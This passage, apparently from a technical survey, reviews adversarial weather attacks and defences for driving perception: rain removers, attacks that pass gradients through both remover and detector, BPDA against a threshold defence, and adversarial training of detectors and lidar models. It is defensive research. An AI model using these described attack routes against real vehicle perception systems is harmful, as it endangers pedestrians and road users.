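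This comparison also has weaknesses. The segmentation figures come from only 25 hand-labelled images from each set, and PSPNet was trained on Cityscapes, while YOLOv2 was trained on clear nuScenes images. The clear and rainy photographs also show different scenes, and the rain appears mainly as dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, with no visible streaks. Still, the near-equal losses are a good reason not to treat 15% and 60% as a ranking of the two tasks.

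### Objects that annotators could not see

Labels limit what recall can measure in real bad weather. Annotators can mark only what they can see, so the pedestrians best hidden by fog never enter the test. Khairy and Elias (2026) explain in *CADENet* that people drew DAWN's boxes on the degraded images, so the benchmark counts a false alarm when a detector finds a car that the annotators overlooked.

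One system processes each image to improve visibility before running a detector on it. With this step, the detector found 101 more labelled objects but also produced 199 more boxes that counted as false alarms. Some of these boxes were artefacts of the processing, and others contained real objects that had no labels. In one hazy image, for example, the extra box contained an unlabelled vehicle. The images would have to be relabelled to determine how many boxes there were of each kind.

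Khairy and Elias recommend recall as the main measure because unlabelled objects do not affect it. That makes sense for comparing two methods on the same labels, but recall leaves out any pedestrians the annotators missed. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present and fog hides 30 of them from the annotators. A detector finds 56 of the 70 labelled pedestrians and 5 of the other 30. Its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 61%. The benchmark also counts the 5 detections of unlabelled pedestrians as false positives, even though those pedestrians were the hardest to see.

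They also argue that the measured improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, is a lower bound on the real improvement. That holds only if the detector finds few unlabelled objects in the original images, because complete labels would count those detections as correct and raise the starting score too.

Missing labels affect other datasets too. *DinoRADE* (2026) combines a camera with radar, and some of its apparent false alarms on the K-Radar dataset were real objects that had no labeled boxes. *DinoRADE* estimates that weather completely blocks the camera's view in about 4,900 of the dataset's 35,000 frames.

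One remedy is to label objects in data from other sensors first. *AdverseWeatherFusion Supplement* (2020) documents a dataset whose annotators drew three-dimensional boxes in lidar and radar data, projected them into the camera images and then adjusted them. This can reveal an object that is not visible in the camera image, unless the weather has also hidden it from the other sensors.

Rendered weather has the opposite bias because its labels come from the clear image, so they include every pedestrian who was visible before the program added the fog. At β = 0.08, a pedestrian 80 metres away keeps 0.17% of the original contrast, which is less than half a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. No detector could find that pedestrian from the camera image alone, but the benchmark still counts a miss. Heavy rendered weather can therefore lower recall through misses that no detector could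 avoid, whereas real bad weather tends to make recall look too high. An attack paper could correct for this by separately listing objects whose remaining contrast is below one brightness level.

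## Removing adversarial rain before the image reaches the model

When a detector outputs no box for an object because of the weather, lowering the confidence threshold cannot recover the object, but a clearer image might. A rain-removal network estimates what a rainy photograph would look like without the rain. The detector's weights stay the same, so one rain-removal network can serve several models without retraining them. This avoids adversarial training, which *Quaternion-Hadamard Network* (Frants and Again, 2025) estimates takes up to ten times the resources of the original training.

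Zhai and colleagues trained a remover on their own adversarial rain. *PEARL* extended the idea to segmentation and to norm-bounded noise. But a remover is also a neural network, so an attacker can target it too.

### Training on mixed adversarial rain

An ordinary remover learns from pairs of images, one clear and one with rain added. It may fail on rain unlike any in those pairs, so Zhai and colleagues widen the range of training rain in four steps:

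1. Their attack generates several adversarial rain layers.
2. The program draws a random weight for each layer.
3. It multiplies each layer by its weight and adds the results together.
4. It adds this mixture to a training image, which may be clean or already rainy.

With R₁ to R_k for the layers and a₁ to a_k for the weights, the training image is

x + a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + … + a_kR_k

The network learns to turn the rainy image back into the clean photograph. Changing the mixing weights gives a new rain pattern without another search, so a few attacks provide many patterns for training. However, a mixture of optimised rain layers is not itself optimised, so its brightness pattern probably lies somewhere between adversarial and ordinary rain.

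To test the remover, the researchers placed it in front of the classifier Inception v3.

| Images | Accuracy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95.9% | – |
| Rain, no removal | 54.5% | – |
| Rain, ordinary removal | 82.4% | 67% |
| Rain, removal trained on adversarial rain | 85.6% | 75% |

Rain lowered the classifier's score by 41.4 points. Ordinary rain removal restored 27.9 of those points, and removal trained on adversarial rain restored 31.1. Training on adversarial rain added 3.2 points, about a tenth of the 31.1.

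Moreover, this test used ordinary rain. Without removal, the error rate was 45.5%, the same as for the heavier random rain in the attack experiments, where adversarial rain caused more than twice as many errors. The 75% therefore applies to ordinary rain and cannot be treated as a recovery rate under attack. The extra 3.2 points may come from training on more varied rain.

Zhai and colleagues report no detection results for the trained remover, so it is unclear how much of the 69 mAP points that Faster R-CNN lost on KITTI it would restore. Studies of non-adversarial weather suggest that removal can help detectors. *Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024) found significantly better recall after rain removal. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that restoring foggy images of drones helped detectors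 trained only on clear images, but usually left them below their clear-weather scores. Training the detector on fog was more reliable, probably because restoration distorts edges and leaves halos, which alter the small regions that show a distant drone. Distant pedestrians occupy similarly small regions, so the same problem may affect them.

Guesmi and colleagues suggest training a remover on the model's output instead of the picture's appearance. With g for the remover and D for a measure of the difference between two predictions, the goal is

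minimise over the weights of g: D( f(x), f( g( r(x, w) ) ) )

This loss would penalise the remover heavily for erasing a pedestrian but only slightly for leaving a faint streak across the sky. However, it fits the remover to one model f, which loses some of the advantage of a separate remover. They propose it only as a potential defence against their raindrop stickers.

### PEARL: one remover for rain and noise

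*PEARL* starts from a simpler combination, which it calls naive adversarial training (NAT): a standard rain remover in front of an adversarially trained segmenter. The remover is the weak point because it was never trained on adversarial noise. The noise disrupts rain removal, so the segmenter receives a mixture of leftover rain and altered noise.

*PEARL* instead keeps a segmenter trained on clean images and trains only the remover. Each training round has three steps:

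1. Starting from a rainy image, the attack finds the noise within the limit ε that most increases the segmenter's loss.
2. The remover processes the rainy image with this noise added.
3. The program adjusts the remover's weights to bring its output closer to the clean photograph.

An optional extension, the auxiliary mirror attack (AMA), changes the target in the third step. It computes a second noise pattern that lowers the segmenter's loss and adds it to the clean photograph. The remover then learns to produce images that are slightly easier to segment than the originals.

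The table gives the mIoU of a PSPNet on Cityscapes images with synthetic rain and noise of up to 8/255. The remover was trained against BIM, an iterative gradient attack closely related to PGD. CW is an attack with a different objective.

| Defence | Rain + BIM, 3 steps | Rain + BIM, 10 steps | Rain + PGD, 10 steps | Rain + CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Adversarially trained segmenter | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
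| Ordinary rain removal | 9.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| NAT (both) | 38.4 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| PEARL | 47.8 | 41.0 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| PEARL with AMA | 48.6 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 47.7 |

Neither standard defence works alone, because each handles only half of the problem. Improving image quality also doesn't necessarily improve the model's output. The usual measure of image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the mean squared error falls to a tenth. Under rain and PGD, ordinary rain removal raised PSNR from 17.4 to 28.3 decibels, cutting the error to about a twelfth, but mIoU stayed near 2. Conversely, AMA lowered PSNR by 0.1 decibels but raised mIoU by 3 points.

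The paper doesn't report a score on clean images, so the share of the loss that each defense recovered can only be estimated. PSPNets in other studies scored 66 to 76 on clean Cityscapes images. If the paper's PSPNet scored in that range, PEARL with AMA recovered roughly 57% to 66% of the loss under rain and PGD, and NAT recovered 39% to 45%.

The same remover partly protected another segmenter, DeepLabv3, which scored 41.2 under rain and CW, compared with 47.7 for PSPNet.

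In rain without noise, PEARL did worse than ordinary rain removal, with an mIoU of 32.0 against 37.5. This matters because a car will meet ordinary rain far more often than an attack. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the figures do not fit the main results, where PEARL scored 47.8 in rain with three-step BIM noise. Adversarial noise should not raise the score by 16 points. Pixel accuracy instead fell from 96.0% in rain alone to 88.8% with the noise, so the two tests may have calculated mIoU differently. On PASCAL VOC, PEARL and AMA scored 58.4 in rain alone and 43.9 in rain with PGD noise, which is the expected order.

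### Attacks on the remover

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked six rain removers. They used 20 steps of PGD to add norm-bounded noise to images that already contained ordinary rain. A pixel attack pushed the remover's output as far as possible from its normal output. A feature attack did the same to the features that a pretrained network extracts from the output. These features resemble the information a detector or segmenter uses.

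The researchers then ran a segmenter and a pedestrian detector on the removers' output for 100 Cityscapes scenes with rendered rain. Each score below is an average over four noise limits from 1/255 to 8/255. MPRNet and RCDNet are existing rain removers, and the hardened remover is the researchers' own.

| Remover | mIoU, pixel attack | mIoU, feature attack | Pedestrian AP, pixel attack | Pedestrian AP, feature attack |
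|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDNet | 19.2 | 10.0 | 63.1 | 54.3 |
| RCDNet with adversarial loss | 28.6 | 23.7 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| MPRNet | 39.5 | 24.5 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| Hardened remover | 75.9 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 70.3 |
| Hardened, without adversarial loss | 47.5 | 31.1 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| Hardened, without attention | 30.6 | 21.9 | 65.5 | 59.2 |

The hardened remover combines MPRNet with a design that processes the image in three stages and uses a wider area around each pixel. Attention modules reweight its internal features. The adversarial loss penalises any change in the remover's output under the worst noise found, which is a form of adversarial training.

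For the segmenter, the attention modules mattered more than the adversarial loss. Under the feature attack, removing the modules lowered mIoU by 50 points, compared with 41 for removing the loss. Yu and colleagues call the adversarial loss the key component, which fits their image-quality scores. Even without an attack, hardening lowered structural similarity to the clean image (maximum 1) from 0.98 for MPRNet to 0.94.

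Replacing MPRNet with the hardened remover raised mIoU under the feature attack by 48 points and pedestrian AP by only 3. The paper concludes that existing removers are more robust for detection than for segmentation. Another explanation is that neither attack used the pedestrian detector. Both targeted the whole output, where pedestrians cover few pixels.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make a particular object disappear. Their object-sensitive attack adds noise only around that object and makes the cleaned patch resemble another part of the scene. In their example, with noise of up to 4/255, the segmenter labelled a cyclist as ground after MPRNet had processed the image. The cyclist remained in the hardened remover's output. One example gives no failure rate, but a missed cyclist is much closer to the dangerous case than a drop in average mIoU. In another example, the cleaned image looked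 good to a person, but the segmentation failed.

In a second study, *Potential Auto-driving Threat* (2022), Hu, Li and colleagues warped the image instead of adding noise. They trained a network to produce one pattern of small pixel shifts meant to disrupt the rain-removal model RainCCN on any photograph. They also tested a random warp as a control, a kind of comparison that many attack papers lack.

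| Measure after rain removal | No attack | Random warp | Optimised warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the clear image | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| PSNR (decibels) | 27.1 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| YOLOv5 recognition error | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The recognition error measures how much YOLOv5's output differs from its output on the clear image. It rose by 0.03 under the random warp and 0.04 under the optimised one, so if the two warps were equally strong, most of the harm to the detector did not require optimisation. The image-quality scores show a larger gap between the two warps but are hard to interpret, because a warped picture no longer lines up with the clear original. Both scores would therefore fall even if the remover took out every streak.

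Researchers have attacked haze removers in a similar way. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) maximises the difference between the remover's output and the true clear image, adapts an attack that changes a single pixel, and fine-tunes the removers to resist such attacks.

### Optimising through both networks

These studies leave a gap between them. Let x now be a rainy image, g the remover and f the model behind it. The attacks on the first two lines are those of *PEARL* and of Yu and colleagues' pixel attack. The third is the one that a defended system has to withstand:

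model only: maximise over δ L( f(x + δ), y )

remover only: maximise over δ the distance between g(x + δ) and g(x)

both: maximise over δ L( f( g(x + δ) ), y )

The third attack is not much harder to compute, because removers and segmenters are both neural networks and the gradient can pass back through f and then through g to the image. *PEARL* computes its noise on the segmenter alone and describes no attack through the remover. Its evaluation therefore tests whether noise made for the segmenter transfers to the remover and segmenter together, even though the attacks are white-box for the segmenter.

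A small example shows how such a test inflates the result. Suppose one unit of fine-grained noise raises the segmenter's loss by 3, one unit of coarse noise raises it by 1, and the attacker can add one unit in total. An attacker who targets the segmenter alone uses only fine noise. A remover that deletes fine noise but not coarse noise reduces the increase in loss from 3 to 0, so the defence looks perfect. An attacker who includes the remover in the search switches to coarse noise and still raises the loss by 1.

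PEARL's remover was trained on the same kind of noise used to test it, so its estimated recovery of 57% to 66% is best read as an upper limit, and the true figure could be much lower. The hardened remover of Yu and colleagues passed a stricter test in one respect, because the attack used the remover's gradients. But the attack did not use the segmenter or the pedestrian detector, so it may have missed the most harmful noise.

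| Defence | Attack used in the test | Gradients through the defence | Gradients through the model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | None (ordinary rain) | No | No |
| *PEARL* | Noise | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Noise | Yes | No |

QHNet, a newer defence by Frants and Again, is a network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it before a rain, snow or haze remover processes the image. The same weights work with many removers. QHNet resembles the preprocessing defence in *Enhancing robustness of weather removal* (2024). It converts its internal features with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which uses only additions and subtractions, and applies one formula to values above a threshold and another to values below it.

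The 2025 paper argues that this threshold prevents gradient-based attacks because it is not differentiable, but this protection is weak. To train QHNet, its designers had to replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve that gradients can pass through, and an attacker can do the same. In this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence forwards and uses the smooth substitute only to compute gradients.

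Randomising the preprocessing has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average the gradients over many random draws, as Expectation over Transformation does for printed patterns. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024), such attacks easily break most randomised defences.

A different abstract for *Quaternion-Hadamard Network*, apparently from a later revision, reports tests against an attacker who knows the defence and uses PGD, BPDA and Expectation over Transformation. QHNet reportedly still improved robustness more than other purifiers. These tests address the main objection to the 2025 version, but the reported measures of success are PSNR and structural similarity, which were poor indicators of segmentation performance in the PEARL experiment.

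All of these tests of defences against an attacker use noise on top of ordinary rain. For adversarial rain, the search would be

maximise over w in W: L( f( g( r(x, w) ) ), y )

No published study appears to have run this search against a detector or segmenter for driving. It would require little new development, since the rain generator of Zhai and colleagues is already differentiable and the remover only adds one more network to the chain.

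Such a search could succeed by finding streaks that the remover mistakes for part of the scene, such as a thin pole, and leaves in place. It could also succeed by finding rain that leads the remover to erase something real. For example, a remover that deletes narrow vertical shapes could delete a distant pedestrian along with the streaks. The detector would then miss someone it might have found in the untreated image.

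## Training detectors and segmenters on adversarial weather

A model trained to handle adversarial weather needs no rain remover in front of it and runs as fast as before, but training takes more computation. Each training image needs its own search for harmful weather, and each step of that search adds a forward and backward pass through the model. A one-step attack roughly doubles the training computation. The 20 rounds of the KITTI rain attack would multiply it by about 20, and the 300 steps of the raindrop attack on Cityscapes by about 300.

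That may be why, in the main experiments with detectors and segmenters, researchers have optimised simpler changes than rendered rain or snow. They have used shifts in colour and contrast, faint pixel noise and, for lidar, small movements of the measured points. They then tested whether training on these changes also protected the models in bad weather or on unfamiliar streets.

### Worst-case colour and contrast

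Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, trained segmenters on images from a video game and tested them on real streets. Their method, AdvStyle, summarises the look of an image in six numbers: the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each of the three colour channels. Subtracting μ from every pixel and dividing by σ leaves a normalised image x̄, which still shows the whole scene. The attack rebuilds the image with different values:

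x⁺ = σ⁺ · x̄ + μ⁺

The search starts from the mean and standard deviation of each of the image's three color channels and takes one gradient step that raises the segmenter's loss. The segmenter then trains on both the original and the altered image. Taking more steps gave similar results. Only the step size limits how far the six numbers can move, and Zhong and colleagues warn that very large steps may produce unrealistic images.

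Fog over a scene in which everything is equally far away is exactly such a shift. The transmission t in the scattering equation is then the same at every pixel, so I(p) = t · J(p) + (1 − t) · A. Averaging both sides over the image gives

mean of I = t · μ + (1 − t) · A

Subtracting this mean from I(p) cancels A and leaves t · (J(p) − μ). Every pixel's distance from the mean shrinks by the factor t, so

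standard deviation of I = t · σ

AdvStyle reproduces a foggy image exactly when μ⁺ and σ⁺ are set to each channel's mean and standard deviation under fog. For example, if fog of brightness 0.9 halves the contrast of a channel with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean rises to 0.65 and the standard deviation falls to 0.1. A pixel of 0.6, one standard deviation above the old mean, becomes 0.75, one standard deviation above the new mean.

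Fog fades distant objects more than nearby ones. AdvStyle multiplies every contrast in a channel by the same factor, so it fades a nearby car as much as a distant pedestrian. The segmenter therefore never trains on images where the foreground is clear but distant pedestrians are faint. Real fog also blurs distant objects, and neither AdvStyle nor the scattering equation reproduces this blur.

The derivation also suggests normalising each input image, a defence that needs less computation. This simple fog leaves the normalised image unchanged, so the network would be immune to it, apart from rounding errors. IBN-Net normalises its internal features in a similar way. With a ResNet-101 backbone, it raised the average mIoU on real streets from 31.5 to 36.1 without any attack. AdvStyle alone reached 37.3, and the two together reached 42.2, so AdvStyle evidently adds something that normalisation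 does not.

The next table compares ways of altering the training images for a segmenter with a ResNet-50 backbone. It gives mIoU on the validation images of Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary, another collection of street photographs.

| Change to the training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour changes and blur | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 27.4 |
| Optimised pixel noise | 35.4 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 34.0 |
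| Random shifts in colour and contrast | 33.4 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Optimised shifts (AdvStyle) | 39.6 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 |
| Optimised shifts for each quarter of the image | 39.5 | 36.4 | 37.4 | 37.8 |

Random shifts achieved 57% of AdvStyle's average gain, and 87% of its gain on BDD100K, which includes rain, snow and night driving. The random and optimised shifts may have differed in size, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what the optimisation added.

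If each quarter of the image has its own six numbers, the upper half of a street scene, which is usually further away, can fade more than the lower half. This crudely imitates real fog, but it raised the mean by only 0.4 points.

Zhong and colleagues do not report accuracy in bad weather separately, so their results do not show how much of the accuracy lost to bad weather AdvStyle recovers. Much of the accuracy it did recover had been lost because the models were trained on video game images and tested on real photographs. They state that AdvStyle cannot handle rain or snow, because colour and contrast alone cannot represent them, and suggest adding such weather to the training images by other means.

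### Detectors trained on faint noise

For detectors, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, used norm-bounded noise that normally changes no pixel by more than one of 255 brightness levels. Their method, Det-AdvProp, treats each training image as follows:

1. One gradient step produces noise that raises the classification loss.
2. A separate step, starting again from the clear image, produces noise that raises the box loss.
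3. The program keeps whichever noisy image gives the higher total loss.
4. The detector trains on this image and the clear one, using separate normalisation statistics for each.

The separate statistics are meant to stop the noisy images from lowering accuracy on clear ones. The finished detector uses only the statistics for clear images.

Chen and colleagues trained EfficientDet, a family of detectors of increasing size, on 118,000 COCO photographs. They tested it on COCO-C, which applies 15 synthetic distortions at five strengths to COCO's validation images. The last two columns give the share of the lost mAP that each method recovered. The comparison method, AutoAugment, is a fixed set of image edits that an automated search selected for a different detector.

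| Detector | Clean mAP | Distorted mAP | With Det-AdvProp | Share recovered | Share recovered by AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 6% | 3% |
| D1 | 40.2 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 8% | 4% |
| D2 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 5% | 2% |
| D3 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 11% | 4% |
| D4 | 49.3 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 14% | 7% |
| D5 | 51.3 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 12% | 6% |

The best result was a gain of 2.7 mAP for D4, which recovered 14% of the loss. Combining both methods raised D4's recovery to 20%. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly for every detector. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, but longer training doesn't explain the gain, because tripling the rounds of ordinary training brought no improvement on COCO-C. Chen and colleagues did not compare the optimised noise with random noise of the same size.

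These averages mix weather with other distortions. Det-AdvProp improved the results for all 15, with the largest gains for random noise, at 4.4 points for Gaussian noise and 4.1 for shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light. Chen and colleagues show the gains for fog, snow and blur only in a chart, and they don't name the detector that produced the two noise figures. If it was one of the three largest detectors, the other 13 distortions gained 1.7 to 2.5 points on average. Those 13 include a third kind of noise, so the average for fog, snow and blur is probably somewhat lower.

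Attacking the box loss helped less than attacking the classification loss. For D4, the score on distorted images rose to 31.7 with box attacks alone and to 32.6 with classification attacks alone, close to the 32.8 of the full method. Chen and colleagues infer that distortions mainly disrupt classification. Similarly, the confidence of the drone detector tested in fog fell while its remaining boxes stayed in place.

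### Hardened detectors on unfamiliar images

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests detectors on 6,782 unfamiliar images from the internet. One of its six groups of images shows objects in rain, snow and fog. The others contain paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects such as origami. Mao and colleagues compared three detectors with versions trained to be more robust.

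| Detector | Training | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Ordinary | 42.0 | 18.7 |
| SSD | Hardened against attacks (RobustDet) | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| EfficientDet-D1 | Ordinary | 40.2 | 22.0 |
| EfficientDet-D1 | Det-AdvProp | 40.8 | 22.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.4 | 16.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Images in altered artistic styles | 36.7 | 20.4 |

Hardening RobustDet against attacks lowered its score by 26% on ordinary COCO images and by 27%, or five points, on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues conclude that hardened detectors generalise poorly, but the hardening seems to have made RobustDet worse overall, not particularly on unfamiliar images. Losing that much clear-weather accuracy still makes a detector a poor choice for a car. Det-AdvProp, which was designed to preserve clean accuracy, improved both scores.

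Training on images in altered artistic styles, which involves no attack, produced the largest gain. That method has an advantage on COCO-O because the dataset contains a lot of art. Mao and colleagues report only the average over the six groups for these detectors, so the gain in rain, snow and fog alone may be larger or smaller.

### Adding an attack to training on fog

Foggy images are far cheaper for a carmaker to collect than to label. In *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions*, Wang, Shen and Lauer (2024) therefore trained a Faster R-CNN detector on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled Foggy Cityscapes images.

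The method uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher runs on a lightly edited foggy image, and its confident detections serve as provisional labels. The student learns to reproduce those labels on a heavily edited version of the same image, with changes such as blur or missing patches. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated running average of the student's.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the heavy edits often hardly changed the student's output, so the student had little to learn from them. They added norm-bounded noise, optimized over several gradient steps to disrupt the student as much as possible. The attack targets only objects the teacher has found, because regions labelled as background may contain objects the teacher missed. The fog comes from the dataset and stays fixed during the search.

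The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on Foggy Cityscapes, averaged over fog with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres.

| Training | mAP |
|---|---|
| Labelled clear images only | 29.9 |
| Labelled foggy images only | 49.2 |
| Teacher and student, no attack | 49.3 |
| Teacher and student, with attack | 52.0 |
| Teacher and student, with attack and zooming | 54.5 |

The zooming step shrinks images for the student and enlarges them for the teacher, which helps the teacher find small objects. AP for pedestrians was 35.1 with training on clear images alone and 51.1 with the full method.

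Wang and colleagues give no score on clear images, so the share of the loss in fog that their training recovered is unknown. The 19.3-point gap between training on clear labels and training on foggy labels is a partial substitute for the size of that loss. The teacher and student closed this gap without any attack, providing 19.4 points of the total gain of 24.6. The attack added 2.7 points and zooming added 2.5. The gain grew as the program attacked the training images more often, so the 2.7 points are less likely to be chance, but random noise of the same size might have provided part of them.

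The conditions also favoured the method, because the unlabelled foggy images show the same streets as the labelled clear ones and the same renderer produced the training and test fog. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used real daytime and night photographs from BDD100K, and the attack raised mAP from 46.0 to 47.2. This result shows that the attack can also help on real images, although night driving poses different problems from fog.

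Many papers on this problem use "adversarial learning" to mean training a detector against a second network, not searching for images that harm the detector's performance. The second network tries to tell whether the detector's features came from a clear or a foggy image, and the detector learns features that make this impossible.

### Lidar detectors in real fog

*Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training* (Batten and Lomuscio, 2025) comes closer to training on adversarial weather because part of its training data imitates fog. Its detector, PointRCNN, takes a lidar point cloud, which records each point's position and the strength of the returning pulse, and draws three-dimensional boxes around objects.

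Fog droplets reflect part of each lidar pulse. If their echo is stronger than the echo from the object behind them, the lidar records a false point near the sensor. An existing fog simulation calculates both echoes for every point. The fog echo peaks at about the same distance in every direction, so the false points form a ring around the car.

Batten and Lomuscio imitate the ring without calculating the echoes:

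1. The program gives each point a score, its echo strength divided by exp(distance), and selects those with the lowest scores. These are the weak and distant points.
2. It moves them along their beams to a fixed distance from the sensor, adds some random variation and gives them the average echo strength of the whole scan.
3. A gradient attack then shifts points throughout the scan to raise the loss of the detector's first stage, which separates objects from background and proposes boxes.

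The attack can change each coordinate by at most 0.1%, so a point 50 metres ahead moves forwards or backwards by up to 5 centimetres. It doesn't change the echo strengths, because attacking them as well made the results worse.

The Seeing Through Fog dataset provided 3,469 clear scans for training. For testing, it provided 1,847 clear scans and 1,732 scans recorded in real fog. The table gives AP for objects of medium difficulty, first on clear scans and then on foggy ones.

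| Training scans | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 69.4 → 40.0 | 43.7 → 21.0 | 32.8 → 17.5 |
| Simulated fog | 30.8 → 31.9 | 16.6 → 10.1 | 3.9 → 10.0 |
| Adversarial | 68.1 → 36.3 | 42.7 → 24.8 | 32.0 → 26.0 |
| Clear and simulated fog | 69.7 → 43.3 | 35.7 → 18.9 | 23.8 → 24.2 |
| Clear and adversarial | 72.8 → 45.1 | 39.5 → 19.9 | 31.7 → 30.4 |

Training on clear and adversarial scans recovered 17% of the score lost in fog for cars and 84% for pedestrians. For cyclists, it lowered the score by another 1.1 points in fog and by 4.2 points in clear weather. Training on clear scans and simulated fog recovered 11% for cars and 44% for pedestrians, and also lowered the score for cyclists. Training on adversarial scans alone worked best for cyclists in fog, recovering 17% of their loss, but it lowered the score for cars. Batten and Lomuscio suggest that the goals of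 ordinary and adversarial training conflict.

The 84% figure is uncertain because the clear and foggy scans show different scenes. Two of the detectors in the table scored higher on pedestrians in fog than in clear weather. Batten and Lomuscio attribute such results to overfitting to fog, but the pedestrians in the foggy scans may instead have been easier to detect. If so, the true drop from fog was larger than the measured 15.3 points, and the share recovered was below 84%.

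They also trained detectors with only parts of the method, without adding the clear scans. These are the AP scores in fog, again at medium difficulty:

| Training scans | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40.0 | 21.0 | 17.5 |
| Imitation fog, no attack | 36.6 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Attack, no imitation fog | 34.3 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| Both | 36.3 | 24.8 | 26.0 |

For pedestrians, the whole gain came from the small shifts. For cyclists, the small shifts and the imitation fog each lowered the score when used alone but raised it when combined. The detector trained with the attack alone also scored only 17.6 on easy pedestrians in fog, well below its 26.4 on medium ones. Results this erratic suggest that chance differences between training runs play a part.

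Batten and Lomuscio did not test random shifts of the same size, or clear scans combined with imitation fog but no attack, so the advantage of up to 6 points over simulated fog doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed. They varied the size of the shifts and found that the best size was smaller for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. A shift of 5 centimetres is a tenth of the width of a person half a metre wide.

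There are three reasons to doubt that these gains would carry over to cameras. Fog adds false points to a lidar scan and removes real ones, while in a camera image it lowers contrast. The attack moves points through space, which has no close equivalent in an image because pixels stay in place and only their values change. The lidar attack also worked best when it left echo strength unchanged, and a camera records only the strength of light.

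Fog also weakens lidar and camera signals differently. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of its power that remains is exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α measures the density of the fog. A camera image keeps exp(−βd) of its contrast, where β and d are the corresponding coefficient and distance. With both coefficients at 0.02 per metre and an object 50 metres away, 14% of the pulse's power remains, compared with 37% of the image contrast. However, a lidar echo that is still detected gives an accurate distance, while the faded camera pixels mix light from the object and the fog.

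### Testing with the weather used in training

A defence can appear stronger than it is if the test uses the same kind of weather as the training. Researchers might train a model on rain from a generator, then test it on new rain from the same generator. Let G be the set of weather that the generator can produce, and W a larger set that includes G and other plausible weather. For any model,

max over w in G of L ≤ max over w in W of L

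The worst case in G cannot be worse than the worst case in W, so the test may miss the most damaging weather.

*Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, the 2022 workshop paper that criticised tests on random weather, also makes this second criticism, describing tests on samples from the generative model used in training as heavily biased. For a fairer test, it produces rain and snow with physics simulators and compares several training methods under the same conditions. It reports that, on two sets of street-view images, this bias affected earlier evaluations. The models tested were classifiers, so the size of the effect for detectors and segmenters is unknown.

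The raindrop experiment with classifiers supports the same conclusion, since training on generated drops protected the classifiers less against real water than against other generated drops.

The studies of detectors and segmenters differ in how far their tests depart from their training.

| Study | Changes made in training | Test images | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Colour and contrast shifts | Real streets in mixed conditions | Unknown |
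| Chen and colleagues | Faint noise | 15 synthetic distortions | 5% to 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | Synthetic fog and faint noise | Fog from the same renderer | Unknown |
| Batten and Lomuscio (lidar) | Imitation fog and small shifts | Real fog | None for cyclists, 17% for cars, 84% for pedestrians |

Only Wang and colleagues' main experiment has the problem that the workshop paper describes. The other three experiments test on images unlike those the attack produced, so their results are more credible evidence of general robustness. But none of the four experiments attacks the trained model with optimised weather, so the table does not include a measure of worst-case robustness.

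### What ordinary training achieves

Adversarial training is worth using only if it works better than adding ordinary bad-weather images. In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv5 detectors on BDD100K to detect two classes, vehicles and people, and tested them on real fog, rain and snow from DAWN. For each method of generating artificial weather, they added about 1,000 checked images each of fog, rain and snow to the training set.

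The table gives mAP. All rows except the first include ordinary edits such as colour changes, blur and blending two images.

| Training images | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad weather, without these edits | 50.6 | 47.8 | 47.2 |
| No bad weather | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| With real bad weather | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| With weather rendered from formulas | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| With weather from a GAN | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
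| With weather from style transfer | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 |

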